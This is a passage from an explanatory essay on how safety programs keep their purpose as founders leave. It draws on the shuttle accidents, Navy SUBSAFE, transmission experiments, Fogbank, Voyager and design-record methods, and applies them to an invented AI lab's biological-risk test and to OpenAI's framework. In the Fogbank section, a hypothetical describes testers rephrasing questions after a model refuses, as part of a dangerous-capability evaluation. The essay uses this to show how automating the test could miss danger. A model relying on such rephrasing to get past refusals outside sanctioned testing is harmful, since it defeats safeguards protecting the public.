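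The model is also hard to prove wrong. Nearly every organization is short of money or time, so investigators can find both pressures after almost any accident. To explain why the Navy's program recovered in the 1980s, we also need to know who resisted those pressures. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them, and he preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, which is roughly what SUBSAFE's audits do.

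### How damage came to seem normal

In a 1996 book on Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA's engineers interpreted warnings and called the process the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as how departures from safety rules become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

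Under the shuttle's original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings, and insulating foam was not supposed to fall from the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. When each problem first occurred, engineers analyzed it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and approved the next flight. They then treated the next case as within their experience, and if it was a little worse and the crew came home, they extended the range of damage they considered acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this range to an elastic waistband.

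In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off during a launch and damaged a ring on one of the boosters. Managers classified the problem as less serious than similar earlier cases and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. On January 16, 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused because the engineers could not show a need for them, which they could have done only with the pictures. Columbia broke apart during reentry on February 1, killing its crew of seven. In 1986, too, NASA had asked engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

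The 87 successful flights since Challenger gave NASA's managers less reason for reassurance than it seemed. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 percent on each flight, NASA would still have a 42 percent chance of 87 successes in a row. In 1989, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the shuttle was between 97 and 99 percent reliable. At 98 percent, NASA would have an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights.

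Staff turnover made it harder to interpret the foam strike. Boeing was moving the engineers' work from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers wanted to go. In October 2002, NASA had predicted that the move would increase the risk to flights until the end of 2003. The plan for training the replacements was incomplete, and Columbia's last flight was the first on which they worked without supervision from California. The replacements estimated the damage with software called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody asked the experienced engineers for help. Those engineers could still have been consulted, so the handover failed partly because the new team did not know when to ask them for help.

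The Board found that foam and O-rings had followed the same path. This supports Vaughan's idea less strongly than it seems to, because she largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The cases also differed in at least one way, since booster engineers had documented their growing worry about the O-rings before Challenger, but investigators found no similar documents about foam.

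The bigger difficulty with Vaughan's idea is that engineers have to accept some deviations, because no complex machine behaves exactly as its designers expected. The Shuttle program listed 4,222 ways a part could fail and cause the loss of the shuttle and its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Most never caused an accident. Vaughan's idea therefore describes how people get used to danger better than it predicts which danger will kill someone. It does suggest comparing each new problem with the original requirement instead of the last problem that people accepted. NASA had left more than 36 percent of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

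### How fair is the comparison with the Navy?

The Columbia investigators thought NASA should copy the Navy's separation of safety from cost and schedule. Their main comparisons were these:

| | Navy submarine programs | Shuttle program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive a requirement | A technical authority outside program management | The program itself |
| Money for safety | Separate from program managers | Largely from the program |
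| Disagreement | Leaders look for minority opinions | Dissent struggles to reach senior managers |
| Past accidents | Regular training on them | No systematic training for new engineers |

The last difference was especially embarrassing for NASA. Naval Reactors had been teaching its people about the Challenger accident since 1996, and by 2003 more than 5,000 had taken the course. In May 2003, three months after losing Columbia, NASA sent 45 senior managers to the Navy to study the Challenger accident.

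The comparison is uneven, though. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board spent seven months looking for faults at NASA, but for the Navy it relied largely on briefings, a joint NASA and Navy report, and a book by Theodore Rockwell, who had worked closely with Rickover. A similar investigation of the Navy might have uncovered the foundry's false test results 14 years earlier. The Board also chose the Navy programs because they had succeeded, so it could not tell whether failed programs had the same features.

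The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report recommended an independent engineering authority for the Shuttle, similar to the design authorities of the nuclear industry, with its own funding from NASA headquarters and sole power to grant waivers. NASA flew the Shuttle 22 more times without another loss before retiring it in 2011. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about two-thirds.

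### One customer, secure money and no rivals

The Navy's success may owe more to its unusual position than to good organization. It builds submarines for itself, Congress pays for them, and it can't lose customers to a rival navy if a submarine is late. Sullivan also pointed out that the submarine Navy has a single mission and trains everyone much the same way. An AI company that delays a model to finish a safety test may lose revenue and staff to a competitor.

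But the Navy had the same advantages before 1963 and still let Thresher sail with untested joints, so those advantages cannot have been enough to keep submarines safe. NASA was also a government agency with no commercial rival in human spaceflight, so competition does not explain why it did worse than the Navy. The end of competition with the Soviet Union hurt NASA by removing its best argument for a larger budget.

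The objection is strongest on money. The Columbia investigators called SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures", and the Shuttle program was not. But the Navy was not completely protected. The command that runs SUBSAFE hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 overall, and Sullivan told Congress that continuing cuts made him worry about whether it could oversee submarine work properly. It seems reasonable to conclude that secure funding made SUBSAFE much easier to maintain, while its separate authority and audits determined whether the Navy used that advantage.

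The aluminum company Alcoa provides some evidence that a safety program can outlive its founder in a competitive industry. Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987 and made workers' safety his first priority. He required the heads of business units to report every injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent the next one. By Alcoa's figures, injuries that kept someone off work for a day or more fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000, when he left, and to about 0.13 in 2012. His immediate successor, Alain Belda, had worked at Alcoa for three decades.

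Companies report their own injury figures, and can lower them by giving an injured worker light duties instead of a day off. Alcoa could see within months whether its methods were working because minor injuries are common, but catastrophes are too rare to show whether efforts to prevent them are working. At BP's refinery in Texas City, injury rates improved while the equipment that prevented explosions deteriorated, and an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people.

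## What do experiments and field studies show about rules and staff turnover?

Experiments show that a group can keep following a rule after everyone who introduced it has left, though a rule with no visible reason behind it usually fades after a few rounds of replacement. Rules last longer when they are easy to follow, when they are attached to an official position, or when people can see the benefit of following them. Field studies are less clear about how much organizations forget, and later researchers have sharply reduced some of the best-known estimates.

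At NASA, experienced people left while the budget was falling and the management structure was changing, so it is hard to tell how much damage turnover did by itself. In a laboratory, experimenters can replace people and keep everything else the same.

### A false norm about a light

When a person stares at a fixed point of light in a dark room, the light soon seems to move, an illusion psychologists call the autokinetic effect. Muzafer Sherif used the illusion's ambiguity to create a social norm in the laboratory, according to the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect*.

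In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell tested whether such a norm could outlive its founders. People judging alone usually said the light moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell formed small groups made up mostly of confederates, who announced estimates of around 16 inches. After every 30 judgments, a newcomer replaced one member. The confederates left first, then the real participants in order of arrival.

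The first newcomers largely went along with the exaggeration. Traces of it survived for four or five generations after the last confederate left, and then the estimates returned to normal. Jacobs and Campbell had expected the false norm to last longer.

A norm can drift like this without anyone rejecting it, when each person departs only slightly from what they were taught. Suppose each newcomer keeps three-quarters of the exaggeration they hear and otherwise relies on what they see. The extra 12 inches shrink to 9 after one newcomer, less than 7 after two, and less than 3 after five.

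Kalish and colleagues taught a person how one quantity depended on another, tested them, and used their answers to teach the next person. Over time, the knowledge reverted to what learners had believed beforehand, according to Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a guide to software for such experiments. If new staff at a safety program already believe that most precautions are bureaucracy, they will probably come to see a weakly taught rule the same way.

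### Easy and hard strategies

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) compared two strategies that worked equally well in a game where three people had to choose numbers that added up to a target, without talking to each other. They taught some groups an easy strategy and others a hard one, then replaced the members one at a time. The easy strategy survived to the end of the experiment. Groups that began with the hard one gave it up within a few generations and found simpler ways to play.

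MacNeil and Sherif found a similar pattern in 1976, when they repeated the light experiment with norms that differed by varying amounts from what people normally see. The more arbitrary norm faded faster. Jacobs and Campbell's basic finding therefore does not depend on a single laboratory.

Weick and Gilfillan's groups were right to drop the hard strategy because it gained them nothing. But a newcomer to SUBSAFE who has never heard of Thresher might mistake its signed records for a needlessly hard strategy too.

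### The light operator

In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker tested whether an official setting makes a norm last. She used the same light and a confederate who gave high estimates. Some participants learned only that another person would be judging with them. Others learned that they were members of an organization. A third group also learned that the more experienced member held the office of "Light Operator".

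Each participant then became the experienced member for the next newcomer, for three generations. The norm weakened most when it rested on one person's influence and least when that person held an office. In further experiments, participants who had learned the norm from an office-holder later kept to it more closely and were harder to talk out of it. Zucker did not reward conforming or punish refusing.

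Zucker (1987) later identified two features that theories of institutions share: people treat a way of acting as a fact outside themselves, and formal structures hold it in place without depending on particular people. The Navy's technical authority for submarines fits this description fairly well, but OpenAI's promise of computing power does not, because it depended heavily on Sutskever and Leike.

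But people passed on a falsehood more reliably when someone held the title of Light Operator. Participants may have assumed that somebody with an official position knew more about the light. The test also lasted only three generations, and the title was easy to respect because nobody wanted the light operator to be wrong. A head of safety has a much harder job when their decision would delay a profitable product.

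### Reasons, myths and orders

In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues studied groups that had a useful rule to pass on. Each group of four students agreed on whether to solve a word puzzle from a red card or a blue one. A red puzzle paid each student 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but made the group wait before choosing again. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

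Because a puzzle took about a minute, the length of the wait determined which color paid better. If every puzzle had taken exactly a minute, a student would have earned these amounts in one 12-minute generation:

| Wait after a blue puzzle | Choosing only red | Choosing only blue | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Leaned weakly toward blue and kept changing |
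| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | Mostly chose red, with some large reversals |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | All strongly preferred red by the fourth generation |

With the longest wait, the groups learned to resist the larger immediate payment and taught newcomers to do the same. With the shortest wait, the real advantage of blue was only about 14 cents per generation, luck with the puzzles mostly hid it, and no strong tradition formed. The benefit of a safety rule is often even harder to see.

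Experimenters have also had chains of people build towers, measuring each tower either immediately or five minutes later, after testing its stability. When the towers were measured immediately, they clearly improved from one generation to the next. When measurement was delayed, builders found it harder to tell whether a new idea would work. They copied their predecessors more, and their towers hardly improved. A lack of clear feedback can therefore make people stick to an old design, even if it is the wrong one.

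Baum and colleagues also recorded what the students told newcomers. Students gave accurate explanations about eight times as often as myths, such as an exaggerated wait time, and myths about eight times as often as bare orders like "Just choose red". Some groups deliberately chose the worse color once to show a newcomer what happened. With the three-minute wait, they did this in 13 of 72 generations.

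Myths made up about 10 percent of what newcomers heard in the groups with longer waits, compared with 4 percent in those with the shortest. Baum and colleagues suggest that exaggeration might have made newcomers comply faster, but they did not record whether newcomers resisted. The students also chose how to teach, so the experiment cannot show that a rule taught with its reasons outlasts the same rule taught as an order.

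The economists Schotter and Sopher came closer to testing this in 2003. Their players took turns at a game in which two people do best by settling on the same convention, though each prefers a different one. Before leaving, players could advise their successors. Advice did far more to establish a convention than access to the record of earlier games, so successors apparently need somebody to tell them what the record means.

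### What the laboratories left out

In the light experiments, people abandoned the norm because it didn't match what they saw. Nobody made money by abandoning it, and nobody got hurt. AI companies have mostly loosened commitments that were expensive to keep while their rivals were advancing quickly, so the experiments may overstate how long rules would last at such a company.

The experimental conditions could also make rules seem more fragile than they would be in a safety team. The participants were strangers who overlapped for minutes and had no archive, no training and no reason to care about a light, whereas a safety team can work together for years and choose whom to hire. In an experiment that Baum and colleagues describe, groups made and traded origami while the experimenters replaced one member of each group about every 20 minutes. Production rose over the generations, so turnover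 need not make a group worse at its work.

Difficulty, official standing and visible benefit have plausible equivalents in any workplace, so their effects are more likely to carry over than the figure of four or five generations, which is not an estimate of how long a safety commitment lasts. There is less evidence from workplaces where mistakes injure people, though one trial measured how a new routine for handing over hospital patients affected medical errors.

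### How quickly do shipyards forget?

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Workers needed far fewer hours per ship as the yards gained experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that knowledge gained from production depreciates rapidly, and that the total number of ships a yard has built greatly overstates how much of that knowledge remains.

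The depreciation rate is the share of accumulated experience that stops being useful in a given period. Economists estimate it with a formula like this:

experience this month = (1 − depreciation rate) × experience last month + last month's output

They then look for the rate that best explains how many hours each ship or aircraft took. Argote and colleagues' central estimate for the shipyards was about 25 percent a month. The economist Lanier Benkard (2000) estimated about 4 percent a month for Lockheed's TriStar airliner, which became more expensive to build after production slowed.

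For example, suppose a factory has experience equivalent to building 100 units and then builds nothing for a year. Suppose also that each doubling of experience cuts the hours needed to build a unit by 20 percent, so each halving raises them by 25 percent.

| Monthly depreciation | Experience left after a year | Hours needed for the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 61 units | 17 percent more |
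| 25 percent | 3 units | About three times as many |

The depreciation rate also limits how much experience a factory can accumulate when it never stops. At a steady pace of production, experience levels off once the amount forgotten each month equals the amount gained from that month's output. With 25 percent monthly depreciation, experience levels off at four months' worth of production, however long the factory has been open, compared with 25 months' worth at 4 percent.

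But both estimates may be much too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the shipyard data from National Archives records and allowed for differences in what the yards were building. He found far less forgetting, and possibly none.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) made a similar objection to the aircraft estimate. They added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to their model, because airlines sometimes took parts from unfinished planes for the grounded ones. These disruptions explained most of the rise in costs on another airliner, the MD-80, and left a much smaller role for forgetting on the TriStar. Clement (2011) recounts in *Is forgetting a problem?* that Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at the MD-80's manufacturer, so they knew what went wrong on the assembly line. But they did not have Lockheed's data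 on parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

They also found that costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, which suggests that the organization kept its knowledge of how to build aircraft while its workers were away. But supervisors stayed and worked on the production line, so the strikes provide little evidence about what would happen if supervisors left too, which is the case that matters when founders depart.

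### Does turnover cause the forgetting?

An organization can forget because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. Argote and colleagues found no clear sign that the shipyards' hiring and departures explained the loss. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two causes by following ambulance companies and their individual workers. Turnover had about twice the effect of declining skill. This might differ from the shipyard result because ambulance crews rely more on personal judgment than welders do.

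Ton and Huckman (2008) found that standard procedures can reduce the harm from staff turnover. They studied four years of turnover at the stores of an American retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Turnover did little harm where managers insisted on the chain's prescribed procedures, and much more where they did not. Rules can evidently help a store keep performing well despite many departures, even if not everyone knows the reasons for the rules. This should work best while conditions stay the same, because a new clerk can follow instructions to unpack a box but can't rely on them to solve a problem they don't cover.

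All these studies measure how well people do a job, such as building a ship, not whether they remember why a rule exists. Their performance measures can also mislead, because a yard can seem to be learning while its ships become more dangerous. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) found that at Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and quality fell, with quality measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. An AI company that counts how many safety tests each employee completes could make the same mistake.

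### Founders' plans for their staff

From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. They asked founders how they had first planned to attract and choose employees and control their work. Some founders wanted people who would love the company and fit its culture. Others offered interesting technical problems and hired for skill, and a few just paid people and told them what to do.

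These plans continued to affect the companies after the founders stopped running them. Companies whose founders had relied on shared culture, for instance, needed fewer managers and administrators years later. The founder's plan predicted the amount of administration better than the current chief executive's views did. Successors apparently find it hard to undo early decisions about whom to hire and how far to trust employees.

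Companies that changed the plan lost more employees, especially long-serving ones, and were more likely to fail. New chief executives often made such changes. If the same happens in safety teams, a leader who abruptly changes how the staff work may drive out the people who could explain the old rules.

The researchers could not assign changes at random, and a company in trouble is more likely both to change its employment plan and to lose people. They adjusted for many differences between companies but cannot have removed this problem entirely. They also relied on founders' memories of their intentions, which later events can influence. Finally, an employment plan is different from a purpose, so a company could keep its founders' hiring habits for decades and still abandon the work they hired people to do.

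### Health programs after the first grant

Health programs show more directly what happens when the original money runs out. A government or foundation often pays a clinic to start a program, such as screening for a disease, and expects the clinic to continue it alone. In 2005, Mary Ann Scheirer reviewed 19 studies of such programs. In 14 of the 17 studies that reported how many sites continued, at least 60 percent of sites still ran at least one part of the program after the initial funding ended.

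Counting a program as a success when any part of it survives overstates how well programs last, because a clinic that kept the leaflets but dropped the screening would qualify. Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues reviewed 125 studies in 2012 and found that sites more often continued part of a program than all of it, even where they had once carried it out in full. Many of the studies relied on what staff said about their own programs, and few checked whether the surviving parts still worked.

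The parts of a program that disappear may be the important ones. If a screening program loses its follow-up calls, patients still get tests but may never get treatment. Similarly, an AI company might keep testing its models but lose the power to delay a launch when the tests find a problem.

Scheirer found that programs lasted more often when staff could modify them, when the programs fitted the organization's existing mission, and when staff or patients could easily see the benefits. Support from other organizations also helped, as did a champion, someone inside the organization who argued for the program. But a program that survives a funding shock because of one determined nurse is in danger again when that nurse retires.

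## What has to be written down, and what can writing not carry?

A program should write down the purpose of each important rule, the assumptions behind it, the alternatives the founders rejected and the conditions for changing it. Writing cannot fully pass on the judgment needed to see that an old reason applies to a new case. Founders also cannot write down facts they relied on without noticing.

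If a health program depends on one determined nurse, having the nurse write everything down before retiring will never be enough, according to a well-known argument from computer science.

### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that code and documents are secondary. A person who has the theory of a program can work on it, explain and justify it, and answer questions about it.

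His main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. When a second team wanted to extend it, the original builders supplied the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. The second team still proposed patches that would have ruined the design in several major cases, even though the documents discussed at length the features it should have used. The builders saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over without the builders' help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

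Naur thought that programmers who have the theory can do three things that documents cannot do for them:

- They can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and what the program leaves out.
- They can justify each part. A justification may cite a design rule, but somebody still has to judge that the rule applies.
- They can respond well to a request for a change, because they see what the new demand has in common with what the program already does.

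The last ability matters most for a safety program. Naur argued that nobody can reduce such similarities to written criteria, any more than the likeness between two faces. The founders of the invented AI lab could write down that giving a model to business partners counts as release, but they could not list every future arrangement similar enough to count as well.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if the code keeps running and producing useful results. People discover this only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called reviving a program's theory from documents alone "strictly impossible".

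That is probably too strong. Naur later described revival as costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory, but not as impossible. His examples are also anecdotes, and the second team may have failed partly because the documents were hard to use. But others also found that documents fell short. In the early 1970s Harry Collins, the sociologist who later studied LIGO, followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. The successful ones had contact with people who had already built one. Part of what those people passed on was tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. Even Gaudí's successors, who recovered so much from broken models, had two directors who remembered his lectures.

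### Fogbank and the missing impurity

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on American submarines. The United States stopped making it after finishing the last W76 in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant.

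Engineers reconstructed the Fogbank process from the surviving records and built a new factory, but in March 2007 they found problems in the final batches. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes the explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory later published. The new process made Fogbank purer, and the warhead needed one of the old impurities. The original purification had left that impurity in, but the original team did not know it mattered, so they never documented or controlled it. The new team worked out how much was needed and began to add it deliberately.

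Fogbank supports Naur's view that revival is expensive, but it also reveals a problem he did not discuss. The retired experts could not have explained the impurity, because they had not known about it either. It had come from the old equipment and ingredients without anyone adding it deliberately.

An AI company could lose part of a safety test in the same way. Suppose a contractor who runs the test always rephrases a question when the model refuses to answer, and nobody has thought to mention this. The company then automates the test. The new version is cheaper, but it stops at the first refusal and so finds fewer dangers. The best protection is to run the old and new tests on the same models before dropping the old one.

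Lost knowledge was not the only cause of the trouble, however. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and NNSA spent $69 million on the problem:

| Spending | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant on standby | $24 million |

In 2000, NNSA had identified Fogbank as one of its biggest risks and planned two years of trial production. But the new factory opened about a year late, which left only half that time, and GAO noted that this delay matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly. NNSA had also moved money away from the pilot plant. It had put off developing a substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency warned in its own report on an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again"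 is often wrong.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. It was answering people who used Fogbank to argue for new weapons and factories, so it had a reason to play down the loss of expertise. But the dates support its argument. NNSA was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008, roughly a year after the problem appeared, so the planned trial period might well have been long enough to solve the problem before the deadline.

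### Repairing Voyager 1 from old documents

The repair of Voyager 1 shows how much a team can do with incomplete records. The spacecraft left Earth in 1977, and on November 14, 2023, it began sending unreadable data. NASA (2024) traced the fault to one chip in the computer that packages data for transmission. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* reports that the chip's failure disabled 256 words of memory, about 3 percent of the total. Because the backup computer's memory had failed in 1981, engineers had to move the lost code elsewhere in the remaining memory, in pieces, using radio signals that took 22.5 hours to arrive.

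The project's records made this harder. Suzanne Dodd, who manages the project, told Business Insider after an earlier fault that nobody had pushed for a proper document library when the first engineers retired. Some took their boxes of documents home to their garages. Other boxes are in storage, but the team has to know which engineer worked on the faulty part to find the right one. NASA also said that the people who wrote the documents had not foreseen the problems of a spacecraft this old.

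*Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) had already described "disappearing expertise, in personnel and documentation". Matsumoto, an engineer on the project, reported that its staff had fallen from about 50 in 1990 to about 12. The project had abandoned its test hardware, and it had no simulator for the computer that would later fail. So in 2024 the engineers could not test their new code before sending it and had to check it by reading it. The code worked, and readable data on the spacecraft's condition arrived in April. All four working science instruments were sending data again by June.

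Voyager is consistent with Naur's argument because its team never broke up, and new engineers had joined people who already knew the spacecraft. The task was also unusually well defined. The team had to make the same code work from a different place in memory, and did not need to know why somebody had chosen a particular data format in the 1970s.

The engineers also knew at once that they had succeeded, because they could read the data. A safety team that reconstructs an old test from documents gets no such confirmation, because a test that can no longer detect danger gives the same reassuring result as a working test run on a safe model.

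### Writing down the reasons

In their 1986 paper *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, the software engineers David Parnas and Paul Clements accepted that nobody designs software by moving neatly from a purpose to a finished program, because customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge late, and people make mistakes. But they advised engineers to write the documents as if the process had been rational, much as mathematicians publish a clean proof and leave out their wrong turns, so that newcomers could understand the design without reliving the confusion behind it.

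They wanted engineers to disclose the options they had rejected. Their own policy was to record every alternative they considered, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. Years later, a programmer with the same idea could find out what was wrong with it.

This advice needs some care when applied to a safety commitment. A programmer can work well with any sound reason for a design, but people who inherit a promise also need to know the actual reason, which may be an awkward compromise. Suppose founders choose a threshold because they can afford to test only 100 people, and a later document presents that threshold as the point where danger begins. Their successors may defend the number long after they can afford a better test. A reason written years later may also suit what the writer wants by then. It is safer to write down the reasons when making the decision, date them, and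 keep that version alongside any tidier one.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed a more thorough method in 2000, which she called an intent specification. She based it partly on Rasmussen's work on how people understand complex systems. Engineers arrange everything they know about a system in levels, so that each level gives the reasons for the one below it. Applied to the invented lab's test for biological risk, the levels would look roughly like this:

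| Level | What the lab would write there |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm to prevent, and the assumptions about how it could happen |
| Design principles | Test before outsiders get access, because the lab cannot take back what they learn |
| Required behavior | Which models to test, the threshold, and what follows from a bad result |
| Detailed design | How to choose the participants, tasks and comparison group |
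| Implementation | The actual questions, software and instructions |
| Operation | Test results, complaints, audits and near misses |

Leveson's full version has a further level for managing the project. Links connect the entries, so a reader can move up from a detail to see why it exists, or down from a purpose to see how the system achieves it. If an assumption proves false, the team can follow the links to everything that depends on it. Leveson wrote such a specification for TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. This showed that the method can be used for a real safety system, but not that successors make fewer mistakes with it. A busy team may also let hundreds of links go out of date.

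Short decision records take much less work. The programmer Michael Nygard popularized them in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. Like Chesterton, he worried about newcomers changing what they did not understand. In his format, a team writes a page or two for each important decision, covering the situation, the choice, its status and its consequences. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

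Nygard's format had no separate heading for rejected options, but some later versions have one. That heading is especially valuable for a safety commitment, because a new leader looking for a less demanding rule will often think of one that the founders already considered. But a newcomer can read a hundred short records without learning the program's purpose, so the lab would still need a page that explains it.

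### Remembering where the waste is

Nuclear waste agencies have to plan for successors they will never meet. From 2011 to 2018 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran a project on how people could remember underground waste sites for centuries or longer. The agency wanted to stop future generations from digging into the waste by accident and to let them make informed decisions about it.

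The project recommended two kinds of record. The Key Information File is a single short document in plain language for ordinary readers. It covers what lies at the site, why it is dangerous and where to learn more, and agencies should distribute it widely. The Set of Essential Records is much larger and contains what future specialists would need to understand the site and judge its safety. Somebody has to select these records while experts are still available, because a successor could hardly find the few important pages among millions.

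The project described 35 ways of passing on the information, including archives, markers at the site, museums, international agreements and continued monitoring. It recommended combining methods that would fail for different reasons rather than relying on any one. France's waste agency, for instance, keeps detailed records of a closed site in Normandy on long-lasting paper, with one copy at the site and another in the National Archives.

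Storing a program's reasons in several places helps most when the losses are independent. Suppose a company stores them in four places, each with a 30 percent chance of being lost within some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the company collapses and all four are lost together, the overall risk is nearly 6 percent, and more copies inside the company cannot bring it below 5 percent. A copy at a university or a regulator would help far more because it could survive the collapse.

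Nobody will know for centuries whether the waste project's advice works. An AI company has an easier task because its successors need to understand a document after only five years, and they use the same language and often work in the same building.

### One promise, written out in full

The invented lab promised to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release. On its website this is one sentence. A full record might look like this:

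| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Nobody should be able to start an epidemic with the lab's help. |
| Harm feared | A person with little training uses the model to get past a step where they would otherwise fail. Thousands of people could die. |
| Rule | Before anyone outside the lab can use a new model, the testing team measures how much it helps such a person. If the help reaches the threshold, the lab withholds the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards. |
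| Definitions | "Release" means any access for outsiders, including business partners. "New model" includes an update that makes an old model more capable. |
| Assumptions | Outsiders can reach the model only through the lab's own service. Harmless practice tasks are a fair guide to dangerous ones. |
| Threshold | The model raises the share of novices who complete the practice tasks by 15 percentage points, compared with the tools available in 2021. |
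| Evidence required | A trial with 50 novices in each group and the model's safeguards turned off. The lab must be able to rule out an effect of 15 points. An unclear result counts as reaching the threshold. |
| Rejected alternatives | Waiting for users' reports, because an attacker would not file one. Testing after release, because that is too late. Comparing with last year's tools, because every advance would look small. |
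| Grounds for change | An assumption fails, or a new test finds at least as much danger as the old one when the lab runs both on the same models. Cost or a rival's launch is not enough. |
| Doubts | Fifteen points is about the smallest effect that a trial of this size can usually rule out. Nobody knows whether 14 points is safe. One founder wanted 10. |

The entry on evidence can determine whether the lab releases a model. Suppose 5 of the 50 novices using the tools of 2021 succeed, and 10 of the 50 using the model do. The estimated effect is 10 points, which is under the 15-point threshold, and a manager in a hurry might release the model. But the margin of error for a comparison this small is about 14 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be as large as 24. Because the lab cannot rule out an effect of 15 points, it must treat the model as dangerous. If 5 people had succeeded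 in each group, the plausible range would have ended at about 12 points, and the lab could have released the model.

Without the sentence about unclear results, two leaders could read the same trial and reach opposite decisions, each believing they were keeping the promise. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before both shuttle accidents, when they asked engineers to prove there was a danger.

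A successor could use the other entries to work out whether business partners count as outsiders and why the comparison is with 2021. If every model now completes the practice tasks easily, the tasks may no longer be a fair guide, and the team has grounds to replace them. The entry on doubts gives a successor with more money a legitimate reason to run a larger trial and set a stricter threshold.

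But suppose the lab connects its model to a robotic laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments, with no outside users. The rule as written does not apply, because the model is not released and there is no novice to help. Its purpose clearly does apply, but somebody has to notice that, and Naur thought no document could supply that kind of judgment.

The lab can at least test how much of that judgment the record conveys. While the founders are still there, a new employee could use the record to decide ten invented cases, and the founders could decide the same ten separately. Where the answers differ, the founders have probably left a reason out of the record.

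### What a real framework includes

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework contains much of this. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets criteria for choosing which risks to track. It describes the harm OpenAI fears from biological weapons, gives the threshold in words, and includes conditions for relaxing its requirements.

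The framework gives much less detail on evidence and rejected options. OpenAI describes the kinds of tests it uses but publishes no numerical cutoff or minimum trial size. Its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the results amount to "meaningful" help. The framework also doesn't explain why it compares against the tools of 2021, or what other thresholds OpenAI considered.

There are reasonable arguments for some of these gaps. Details of biological tests could help an attacker, experts may need to weigh evidence that no formula anticipated, and a fixed figure such as 15 points could become meaningless once the tasks changed. But a company could still write everything down without publishing all of it. Like the waste agencies, it could keep a short public document alongside a fuller one for specialists. OpenAI may already do so, but outsiders cannot tell.

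It could publish its reason for choosing 2021 without helping an attacker. Some laws now require companies to give reasons when they change a framework, but a reason for changing a rule is hard to judge if nobody recorded why the company adopted that rule.

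## Who may change the design, and when should they?

The people who approve a change to a safety rule should understand why the rule exists and should not gain from weakening it. Nuclear operators give this job to a design authority, a named body that must understand a plant's design and approve every change to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have people with similar duties, though OpenAI's can only advise.

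Records alone don't protect a design. In 1979, people working on a hotel in Kansas City had the original drawings in front of them and still made a fatal change.

### One rod or two

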